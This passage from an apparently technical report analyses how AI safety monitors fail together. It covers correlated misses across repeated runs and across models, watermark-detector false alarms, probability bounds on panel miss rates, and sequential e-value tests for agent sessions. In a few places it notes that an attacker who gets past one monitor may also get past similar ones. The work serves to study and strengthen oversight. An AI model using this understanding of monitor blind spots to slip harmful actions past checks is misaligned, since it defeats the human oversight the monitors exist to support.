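Bay and Yearick analysed much longer runs, with 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. The correlations between attempts at the same problem were between 0.41 and 0.61. The 10,000 attempts at each problem gave about as much information about a model's average accuracy as two independent attempts would have.

A system that uses voting returns the most common answer from repeated attempts. In the log of 500 problems, the small Llama model was right about 27% of the time on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, at least one was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and this figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. When the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

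A yes-or-no monitor would gain even less from voting. The Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting reached 45% because the wrong answers were scattered over many values, so a correct answer could win with less than half of the votes. When a monitor misses a bad action, only one wrong verdict is possible, so the wrong votes can't split. As in a very large panel, more votes don't help if θ is above one half.

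### Five checks by one monitor

Suppose an operator runs one monitor five times on every action. A single run misses 10% of bad actions, and the correlation between runs is 0.75. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the five checks are equivalent to 5/4, or 1.25, independent checks. Adding more runs can raise that number only towards 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

Under the beta-binomial model, the first run has a 10% chance of missing. If it misses, the second run has a 77.5% chance of missing too. The chance rises to 87% for the third run, 91% for the fourth and 93% for the fifth, assuming each time that all earlier runs missed. Multiplying the five chances gives a 5.7% chance that all five runs miss, compared with 0.001% if the runs were independent.

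How much this matters depends on how many flags the operator requires:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Misses if checks are independent | Misses at a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five flags | 0.001% | 5.7% |
| At least three of five flag | 0.86% | 9.7% |
| All five flag | 41% | 15% |

A majority vote takes five times as much computation as a single check and lowers the miss rate from 10% to 9.7%. Zhang and Martinez found the same pattern in simulations of ten judgements per item. When the judgements were independent, a majority vote classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single judgement. At a correlation of 0.75, the figures were 86.7% and 86.2%.

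Raising the alarm if any run flags an action makes repeated runs more useful, because it catches borderline actions. If a single run has a 50% chance of missing an action, five runs all miss it only 3% of the time. Actions that a single run almost always misses (θ close to 1) still get through. The rule also adds false alarms. If a single run flags 5% of harmless actions and those errors have the same correlation, the false-alarm rate rises to 7.7%.

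The 5.7% figure assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution. A common-cause model with the same miss rate and correlation gives 7.7%. The correlation of 0.75 comes from programming problems, so an operator should measure it for their own monitor. But even at a correlation of 0.5, five checks are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones.

### How a watermark detector counts marked words

Repetition within a single text can also cause false alarms. Watermark detectors are a good example, because researchers can test them on huge numbers of texts known to be harmless.

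A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its writing so that a detector can recognise it. In the design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom "green list" for each new token. The list contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and the watermark makes the model more likely to choose from it. The detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens.

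In ordinary text, each token has a chance γ of being green. If the tokens are independent, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. The binomial tail from the observed count upwards is then the text's p-value, the chance that ordinary text would have at least as many green tokens. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is small enough.

When γ is one quarter, 256 tokens of ordinary text contain 64 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The original design used a threshold of four standard deviations above the average, which here means at least 92 green tokens. A normal curve puts about 32 texts in a million beyond four standard deviations, but the exact binomial probability of 92 or more green tokens is about 65 in a million. The normal approximation therefore understates the false alarm rate by a factor of two, even if the tokens are independent.

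### How repeated phrases cause false alarms

The green list depends only on the key and the preceding tokens, so if the same short phrase occurs twice, its last token is green both times or neither time. The second occurrence adds to the count but provides no new evidence, just as a second run provides none if it always repeats the first verdict.

Suppose 40 of the 256 tokens are line breaks, each preceded by the same tokens. This combination has a one-in-four chance of being green, and if it is, all 40 line breaks count as green. The other 216 tokens include 54 green ones on average, so the expected total is then 94, above the threshold of 92. Such a text sets off a false alarm about 16% of the time, compared with 0.0065% if all the tokens were independent.

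That 16% is an average over possible keys. A real detector has one key, and with that key the line-break combination is green either in every document or in none. The detector would therefore flag about two-thirds of documents formatted this way, or practically none of them. Depending on the key, a test of the detector would show far too many false alarms or no problem at all.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large-scale check of false alarms. Earlier tests had used around 500 ordinary texts, too few to measure a rate of a few in 100,000. Fernandez and colleagues scored 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys, for a million results per configuration, and found many more false alarms than the normal approximation predicted. Using the exact binomial tail instead reduced the discrepancy but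 did not eliminate it. One article, about a genus of insects, contained a long run of line breaks and had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, although no watermarked model had written it.

Scoring each distinct combination of preceding tokens and current token only once solved the remaining problem, repetition. In the example above, the 40 line breaks would count as one token, and the binomial test would use 217 tokens instead of 256. With this change, the observed and predicted false-alarm rates matched closely, except in a variant where the green list doesn't depend on the preceding tokens. The original design paper had already recommended skipping repeats, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that this brought the false-alarm rate much closer to the prediction.

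An operator who counts flags over an agent's session can use the same method. If an agent retries one harmless command ten times and the monitor wrongly flags it each time, those ten flags are close to a single piece of evidence. Counting each distinct command once keeps the repeated flags from causing a false alarm. But persistent retries may themselves be a sign of trouble, so the operator may want a separate rule for them.

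### Calibrating detectors on ordinary text

Removing repeats within each text doesn't make the remaining tokens independent. Some phrases are common throughout the language, and a key can by chance mark too many of them green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) therefore scores each distinct phrase once and also tries many candidate keys, choosing one whose p-values on ordinary text are close to uniform, as they should be if the test is correct. *TextSeal* (2026) checked its detector's false-alarm rate on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, enough to verify rates down to roughly one in 100,000.

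Dependence can also make false alarms rarer. *TANGO* (2026), a watermark for models that fill in masked words rather than write left to right, assumes that matches at different positions are independent. In a test on one model, random tokens scored close to the predicted average of zero, but natural text averaged −0.46 because the marks on nearby tokens were correlated. Natural text was therefore slightly less likely to reach the threshold of 4 than the formula implies. *TANGO* still calibrates the threshold separately for each model, because the error could go in the other direction.

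None of the 500 natural texts crossed the threshold, which gives an upper limit of 0.74% on the false-alarm rate. The formula predicts a rate of about 0.003%. Confirming a rate that low by counting would take roughly 95,000 independent texts with no false alarms.

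## How far different models fail together

Repeated runs of one monitor share nearly all of its weaknesses, so operators who want a more varied panel usually try models from different developers. Researchers have found that different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, but they still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

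*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, using published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the paper counts how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Stanford's HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
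| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option, if picked at random | 13% | 33% |

More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In a regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The rate was 74% for two models one standard deviation above average accuracy and 52% for two models one standard deviation below. Having the same developer added 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared base architecture added 8.

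Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator who put both on a panel would have paid for two monitors but gained little over using one.

Models also agree on wrong answers in a narrow professional field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' answers grouped more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

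These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A panel's miss rate depends on how often both are wrong, so an operator can't use the percentages as pairwise correlations. Two models could each fail on 10% of questions, fail together on 1%, as independence predicts, and still choose the same wrong option every time they fail together. The measure is useless for monitors, because a bad action has only one possible wrong verdict, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. Agreement on wrong answers is still a good reason to suspect that models share the causes of their errors, since difficulty alone wouldn't make two models pick the same wrong option out of nine.

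### More capable models and more similar mistakes

A measure that does apply to monitors comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the observed agreement, the average chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own stated probabilities. *E* is the agreement expected from independent models. If the models give the right option average probabilities *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, then

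*E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1).

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and agree on 80% of all questions. Then *E* is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and κ is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58.

When two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts on bad actions and have the same miss rate, κ equals their pairwise correlation. For example, if each misses 10% of bad actions and their correlation is 1/11, they agree on 83.6% of bad actions, compared with the 82% expected if their misses were independent. κ is then 0.016/0.18, or about 0.09.

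Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend, though they call that analysis preliminary.

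Faulty answer keys could explain part of the overlap in models' errors, because they can make correct answers look like shared mistakes. If 2% of the questions have a wrong key, they account for at most 5% of the recorded errors of a model that fails on 40% of questions, but up to 20% for a model that fails on 10%. The same number of bad keys would therefore inflate the overlap more for better models. This problem also affects Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models.

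A monitor can also share weaknesses with the model it watches. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy, which was necessary because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

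Goel and colleagues worry about AI oversight in general because, as models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and rely more on other models to find them, while those other models become more likely to make the same mistakes. They also found that when a larger model was trained on a smaller model's labels, it improved more if the two made different mistakes. These results are correlations, and they note that showing cause and effect would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

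### What averaging and voting gain

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether errors in different models' forecasts can offset each other. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. Excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average only to 0.78.

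By the design-effect formula, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18, independent ones. Averaging them reduces the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it looks, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose their forecasts independently, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.04 for each forecaster's forecasts, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. Spiro compares the models' correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found for human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need people's errors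 on the same questions.

Majority voting on the Colombian law questions also improved accuracy less than it would have if the models' errors had been independent. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. If they had erred independently at their individual rates, the vote would have been right more than 98% of the time.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would probably have helped an operator who didn't know which model was best. An operator with enough labeled cases to identify the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have done better to use it alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, but that conclusion is too strong given how many models the vote beat.

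Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from voting survives when models write code. They used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt, with five programs for every combination. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the others on a larger set. Their main measure is

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members),

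where a program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.

| Who wrote the versions | Share of the gain, three versions | Share of the gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The average program was reliable on 88% of problems, and the vote of five on 91%. This 3-point gain was a 0.44 share of the gain expected from independent versions, which implies that five independent versions would have reached roughly 95%. Using several languages helped a little (a share of 0.44, against 0.37 for one language), and changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination of models beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS, which was reliable on 98% of problems by itself.

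The independent baseline assumes that all tests of a program are equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects differences in difficulty rather than shared faults. Nogueira and colleagues therefore also read roughly 650 faulty programs, and found that programs could fail different tests for the same reason. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of using a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring the layout of its cells. Two monitors that miss different test cases could similarly share a weakness that the table of misses doesn't reveal.

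In this study, the stronger models had less similar failures, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. The weaker models often shared simple errors that the stronger ones avoided. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly. Multiple-choice questions may make strong models' errors more similar by offering all of them the same tempting wrong option, while a program can go wrong in many ways. The measures also differ, so an operator can't assume that better monitors will have either more or less correlated misses.

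### Forty-eight versions and one geometrical mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. They kept the specification and the entry requirement, and again ran a million random inputs. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that met the requirement.

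Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which the specification requires. Many versions did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than necessary, so these versions wrongly reported that the points didn't fit. Versions from different agents and in all three languages contained this mistake.

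Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible panels of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a panel. They call this the strongest evidence to date that redundant programs written by agents are useful in practice. A threefold reduction is useful when extra versions are easy to produce. But if the versions had failed independently at the same rates, a panel would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, because the 115 expected joint failures would be spread over 1,128 pairs and each panel contains three pairs.

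The published counts can be explained simply if 18 of the versions all fail on the same 419 inputs. A panel of three would then fail on those inputs whenever it included at least two of the 18. That describes 5,406 panels, or 31%, and the others almost never fail. The average number of failures per panel would therefore be about 31% of 419, or 131, which matches the average that Ron and colleagues observed. An operator who picked three versions without testing them together would have about a two-in-three chance of getting an excellent panel and a one-in-three chance of getting a panel no better than one of its faulty members.

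### Why a majority can fail when almost nothing defeats every model

High correlations between models are compatible with Chen's audited result, in which none of 330 mathematics questions was missed by all 67 models. An all-miss failure requires every model on the panel to be wrong, whereas a majority vote fails when half of them are.

Suppose five of the panel's ten monitors are built on model A and five on model B. The five A monitors all miss the same 10% of bad actions, and the five B monitors all miss a different 10%. The correlation between two monitors' misses is 1 within each group and −0.11 between groups, with an average of 0.38 over the 45 pairs. No bad action gets past all ten monitors, so the all-miss rate is zero, and an operator who accepted a single flag would catch every bad action. But the panel needs six flags to raise the alarm, and it gets only five on 20% of bad actions.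 It therefore misses twice as many bad actions as any one of its monitors would alone.

The studies of law and code show the same gap between majority failures and all-miss failures:

| | Average member fails | Majority fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models on Colombian law | 25% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| The same, if independent | 25% | under 2% | less than one in a billion |
| 3 program versions | 0.039% | 0.013% | about 0.002% |
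| The same, if independent | 0.039% | 0.00003% | less than one in a billion |

The 0.002% figure assumes that a group of 18 versions have the same 419 failures. All three members come from this group in 4.7% of panels. Failures that every panel member misses are rare in both studies, but still millions of times as common as they would be if members missed failures independently.

The 1.6% represents five questions, some of which may be unfair. One was about a document the models had not received, Manrique and colleagues judged another ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested legal doctrine. The other two look more like a weakness the models share. The correct options were "both" and "none", but the models tended to choose a specific, plausible option.

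On the other 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Luck alone could explain this, since 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, though Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the models collectively know the answers. Chen's result is harder to explain by luck, because a guess is unlikely to solve a mathematics problem without answer options.

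For monitors too, a low all-miss rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also low, because one monitor that flags everything would bring a panel's all-miss rate to zero. Monitors have one advantage over models that answer questions, which is that a single flag can raise an alarm or send the action to a person for review. A correct answer from one model in 15 is useless to someone who doesn't know which model to believe.

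All-miss rates can be large. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows that different models can agree closely enough for all of them to reject the same applicants.

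### How much of this applies to monitors

Most evidence on how far different models fail together comes from question answering and coding, and researchers have published very little on panels of monitors built from different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors tend to fail together when they read the same evidence. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that more skilled monitors agree with each other more, largely because they recognise the same bad actions.

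The correlation between monitors could be higher or lower than the correlation between models on a benchmark. An operator can give monitors different information about an action, which may make their misses less alike than those of models answering the same question. But an attacker who gets past one monitor will try the same thing again and may get past similar monitors too, whereas benchmark questions don't adapt. Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes also tend to shrink as failures become rarer, and the models in the law study were wrong about a quarter of the time.

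Uncertainty about the correlation is large enough to change an operator's plans. Under the beta-binomial model, increasing the pairwise correlation from 1/11 to 0.5 raises the miss rate of the panel of ten from 2.2% to 9.1%, almost as high as a single monitor's 10%.

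## Bounds that hold when the dependence is unknown

An operator who doesn't know which model of shared failures is right can instead calculate the highest system-miss rate consistent with the measurements. For the panel of ten, this maximum depends heavily on whether the operator knows only how often each monitor misses or also how often groups of them miss together.

### The worst case for given miss rates

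The Chernoff derivation began with Markov's inequality, which limits the chance of five or more misses to 0.2, however the failures are related.

No better bound follows from the miss rates alone, because some panels reach 0.2. Suppose that on 20% of bad actions exactly five monitors miss, chosen at random each time, and that on the other 80% no monitor misses. Each monitor is among the five half the time, so it misses 10% of bad actions as required, but the panel misses 20%. The panel with five monitors built on model A and five on model B also reached this limit.

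All ten monitors miss together on at most 10% of bad actions, because they can't all miss more often than any one of them does. Ten copies of one monitor reach that limit.

The same problem arises when monitors output scores. *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (Pelekis and Ramon, 2015) describes fully dependent scores that reach Markov's bound, and concludes that the problem is interesting only if the dependence is limited in some way.

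When the miss rates differ, the operator can sometimes get a tighter bound. Suppose one monitor misses 55% of bad actions and the other nine miss 5% each, so that the average is still 10%. Even if the weak monitor missed everything, a system miss would need at least four of the other nine to miss. Those nine average 0.45 misses per bad action, so the chance of a system miss is at most 0.45/4, or about 0.11. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) credits Rüger (1978) with the general rule, which is to set aside the *r* worst monitors, apply Markov's inequality to the rest, and take the lowest result over all *r*. This gives the best possible bound from miss rates alone.

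### Adding the pairwise correlation

If the operator also knows that the pairwise correlation is 1/11, Cantelli's inequality lowers the bound to 0.093. It uses the variance of the number of misses *m*. Each monitor contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and each of the 90 ordered pairs contributes a covariance of 0.09/11. The variance is therefore

σ² = 10 × 0.09 + 90 × 0.09/11 = 1.636.

Cantelli's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to a square. For any *s* of zero or more, five or more misses make (*m* − 1 + *s*)² at least (4 + *s*)². The average of that square is σ² + *s*², so the chance is at most (σ² + *s*²)/(4 + *s*)². The best choice is *s* = σ²/4, which gives

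P(five or more misses) ≤ σ²/(σ² + 4²) = 1.636/17.636 = 0.093.

Counting pairs of monitors that both miss gives a slightly better bound. When five or more monitors miss, there are at least ten such pairs. The average number of pairs is 45 × 0.0182 = 0.818, so by Markov's inequality the chance of five or more misses is at most 0.818/10, or 0.082. A formula by Boros and Prékopa, reproduced by Ramachandra and Natarajan, gives the same value as the best bound obtainable from the average number of misses and the average number of such pairs. A panel reaches this bound if five random monitors miss on 8.2% of bad actions, one misses on 59.1%, and none misses on the rest.

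The same pair data are also consistent with a system-miss rate of zero. If exactly four monitors miss on 13.6% of bad actions and exactly one misses on 45.5%, each monitor's miss rate is again 10% and every pairwise correlation is again 1/11, but the panel always raises the alarm. The pair data therefore allow a range of 0% to 8.2%, and the beta-binomial estimate of 2.2% within it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

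Even if a test finds that every pair of monitors is independent, the monitors may still miss failures together much more often than they would under full independence. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove the exact worst case for pairwise independent monitors with equal miss rates. For the panel of ten, it is 0.045, about 28 times the binomial figure.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the correlation rises. By the Boros and Prékopa formula, at every correlation between about 0.14 and 1, some pattern of failures would make this panel worse than a single monitor. Most correlations that researchers have measured between repeated runs of one model are well inside that range.

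### Adding larger groups

The argument from pairs also works for groups of three or four monitors. A theorem of Linial and Luria (2014), which Pelekis and Ramon prove in two further ways, gives the general form:

P(at least *t* misses) ≤ (sum, over all groups of *k* monitors, of the chance that the whole group misses) / C(*t*, *k*),

for any *k* below *t*. With *k* = 1 it is Markov's inequality. The next table applies it to the panel under three of the earlier models:

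| Joint miss rates used | Independent | Beta-binomial | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single monitors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pairs | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Groups of three | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.129 |
| Groups of four | 0.0042 | 0.059 | 0.42 |
| Actual system-miss rate | 0.0016 | 0.0217 | 0.0110 |

Using larger groups makes the bound much tighter when failures are independent, but looser when they have a common cause. If all ten monitors miss an action, 120 groups of three have missed it, compared with ten groups if five monitors miss it. The formula therefore counts an action twelve times when all ten monitors miss it, so the 1% common cause alone adds 0.12 to the bound.

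The operator can avoid this overcounting with a linear program, which finds the highest value of a sum subject to fixed conditions. The unknowns are the chances of each number of misses from 0 to 10. The program maximises the total chance of five or more misses while keeping the average numbers of misses, missing pairs and missing groups of three at their measured values. For the common-cause model the result is 0.060, less than half the value from groups of three alone.

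These bounds are most useful when the operator has data only on small groups of monitors, for example because different teams tested different pairs. If all ten monitors have run on the same bad actions, the operator can count the system misses directly and put an upper limit on their rate, which is usually more informative than these bounds.

### The generalised Chernoff bound

For the two models of shared failure, the lowest bound so far is 0.055, about nine times the Chernoff bound of 0.0060 for independent monitors. Panconesi and Srinivasan (1997), in *Randomized Distributed Edge Coloring via an Extension of the Chernoff–Hoeffding Bounds*, extended that bound to some dependent failures. The extension needs a number δ such that, for every group *S* of monitors,

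P(all monitors in *S* miss) ≤ δ^|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the size of the group. If δ is no greater than *a*, the share of monitors that must miss for an action to pass, then the usual bound holds with δ in place of the miss rate:

P(at least *an* misses) ≤ exp(−*n* · D(*a*‖δ)).

For the panel of ten, *a* is one half, so the right side simplifies to [4δ(1 − δ)]⁵, which is again 0.0060 when δ = 0.1.

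*Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds* (Impagliazzo and Kabanets, 2010) gives a proof that needs no exponential moments. If each monitor is included in a random group independently with probability *q*, the condition on δ implies that every monitor in the group misses with probability at most (*q*δ + 1 − *q*)¹⁰. In a system miss, at most five monitors flag the action, so the group contains none of them with probability at least (1 − *q*)⁵. The system-miss rate times (1 − *q*)⁵ therefore can't exceed (*q*δ + 1 − *q*)¹⁰. With δ = 0.1, the best *q* is 8/9, which gives the same bound as before, 0.6¹⁰.

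Conversely, if a panel misses more than 0.60% of bad actions, some group *S* of its monitors must miss together more often than 0.1^|*S*|. Impagliazzo and Kabanets show how to search for such a group by sampling groups at random. A panel of ten has only 1,023 groups, so an operator with enough data could check them all.

The extended bound is of little use under the models of shared failure. In the beta-binomial model, all ten monitors miss together once in 92,378 bad actions, so δ has to be at least the tenth root of 1/92,378, which is 0.319. Smaller groups of monitors need smaller values of δ, so 0.319 is enough for every group. The bound is then 0.49, much worse than Markov's 0.2. In the common-cause model, all ten miss on 1% of bad actions, so δ has to be at least the tenth root of 0.01, which is 0.63. The theorem gives no bound because this is above one half.

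### Which dependence removes the exponential decline

The condition on δ requires joint misses to become rarer by at least a constant factor, on average, with each monitor added to the group. Some kinds of dependence allow this. Suppose the panel consists of five pairs of identical monitors and the pairs are independent of each other. The average correlation is 0.11, close to 1/11, and δ is √0.1, or 0.316. For ten monitors the bound is as poor as in the beta-binomial case, but the two differ completely in a larger panel:

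| Pattern of failures | δ, 10 monitors | Bound, 10 monitors | δ, 100 monitors | Bound, 100 monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻²³ |
| Identical pairs | 0.316 | 0.48 | 0.316 | 0.0007 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.319 | 0.49 | 0.75 | None |
| Common cause | 0.63 | None | 0.955 | None |

Exponential bounds still hold when monitors share weaknesses only within small, separate groups, but not when a weakness extends across the whole panel. If each monitor shares its weaknesses with only one other, every additional pair provides another chance to catch the action, so the bound still falls exponentially. In the beta-binomial model, all monitors share the same difficult cases. The more monitors have missed an action, the closer the next one's chance of missing gets to 1, so no constant δ below 1 works for every panel size. Under a common cause, the chance that the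 whole panel misses never falls below 1%.

Test data rarely justify a useful δ. For the panel of ten, the theorem improves on Markov's bound of 0.2 only if δ is below about 0.24, which means all ten monitors must miss together on fewer than about one bad action in 1.7 million. Showing that at 95% confidence would take around five million independent bad actions with no case where all ten miss. The theorem is more useful in mathematics and cryptography, where researchers can often prove a value of δ.

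### Evidence that builds up over a session

When one monitor adds up evidence over a session, the steps come in order, so the operator can bound the probability of false alarms using an assumption about each step given the earlier ones. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, the monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability at most *p*. Multiplying these conditional probabilities shows that the probability of wrongly flagging every step in a set *S* of harmless steps is at most *p*^|*S*|. The generalised Chernoff bound then applies with δ = *p*, even if the steps are not independent.

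The standard tool for such sequences is the martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is a martingale, even if the gambler changes the stakes after each win or loss. A session's total score becomes a martingale if the operator subtracts the expected score at each step, given the past, from the actual score.

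Pelekis and Ramon cite a bound for such totals by McDiarmid (1989), which has the same form as the Chernoff bound. Suppose each step's score is between 0 and 1 and averages 0.05 on harmless steps, whatever happened on earlier steps. The total over 100 harmless steps then averages 5, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most exp(−100 · D(0.2‖0.05)), which is less than one in a million. But the bound applies to the total after a number of steps fixed in advance, while an agent's session can run for any length and a monitor usually checks the total after every step.

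### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality, from 1939, covers all the steps at once. If *M* starts at 1, is never negative, and is not expected to rise at any step of a harmless session, then

P(*M* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A supermartingale is a process that is never expected to rise but may be expected to fall. To see why the inequality holds, suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays fair games and stops on reaching £100. No stopping rule can raise the gambler's average wealth above £1, so by Markov's inequality the gambler reaches £100 at most 1% of the time.

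*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a common way to build *M* by multiplying one factor per step. Each factor, called an e-value, has an expected value of at most 1 in harmless sessions, given the past. The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the chance of the observation in a dangerous session divided by its chance in a harmless one.

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of steps in harmless sessions and 20% of steps in dangerous ones. A flag multiplies *M* by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or 0.842. In a harmless session the expected factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, as required. If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches 100, it goes off in at most 1% of harmless sessions, however long they run.

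Four flags in the first eight steps raise *M* to 129 and trigger the alarm. If the four flags are instead spread over ten steps, with the last two steps both flagged, *M* reaches only 91 and monitoring continues. If the monitor flags 20% of steps in a session, *M* typically grows by about 15% per step and reaches 100 after about 33 steps.

The inequality limits false alarms but not misses. A single flag on a catastrophic action only multiplies *M* by 4, so an operator needs a separate rule for actions too dangerous to allow even once.

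### Using it on AI agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of test to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. A verifier model scores the agent's work after each action. *M* is the likelihood of the whole sequence of scores in runs that end in a wrong answer, divided by its likelihood in runs that end in a correct one. Because *M* compares whole sequences, the scores can depend on each other in any way. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

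Nobody knows those likelihoods exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labeled runs. Ville's guarantee may fail when the ratio is estimated. One variant used Ville's threshold until the last step, then a lower, random threshold at that step. In the three main comparisons, this variant exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on two datasets, HotpotQA and MATH. On HotpotQA, with a permitted rate of 40%, it stopped 41% of successful runs and 84% of failing ones.

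Their own method sets the threshold from data instead. It calculates *M* throughout a set of successful runs, records the highest value in each, and chooses a threshold that few of those maxima exceed. It uses a binomial tail to add a margin for the limited number of runs. On HotpotQA, the method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones, and it kept false alarms within the permitted rate on all six datasets. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, it needs at least 299 successful runs, about as many as a clean test needs to show a 1% miss rate.

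These experiments involved mathematics and question answering, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention unsafe behaviour only as a possible future use. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes another use, checking whether a deployed classifier's predicted probabilities are still accurate. The chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen limit no matter when or why the operator stops checking.

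### What harmless behaviour must still satisfy

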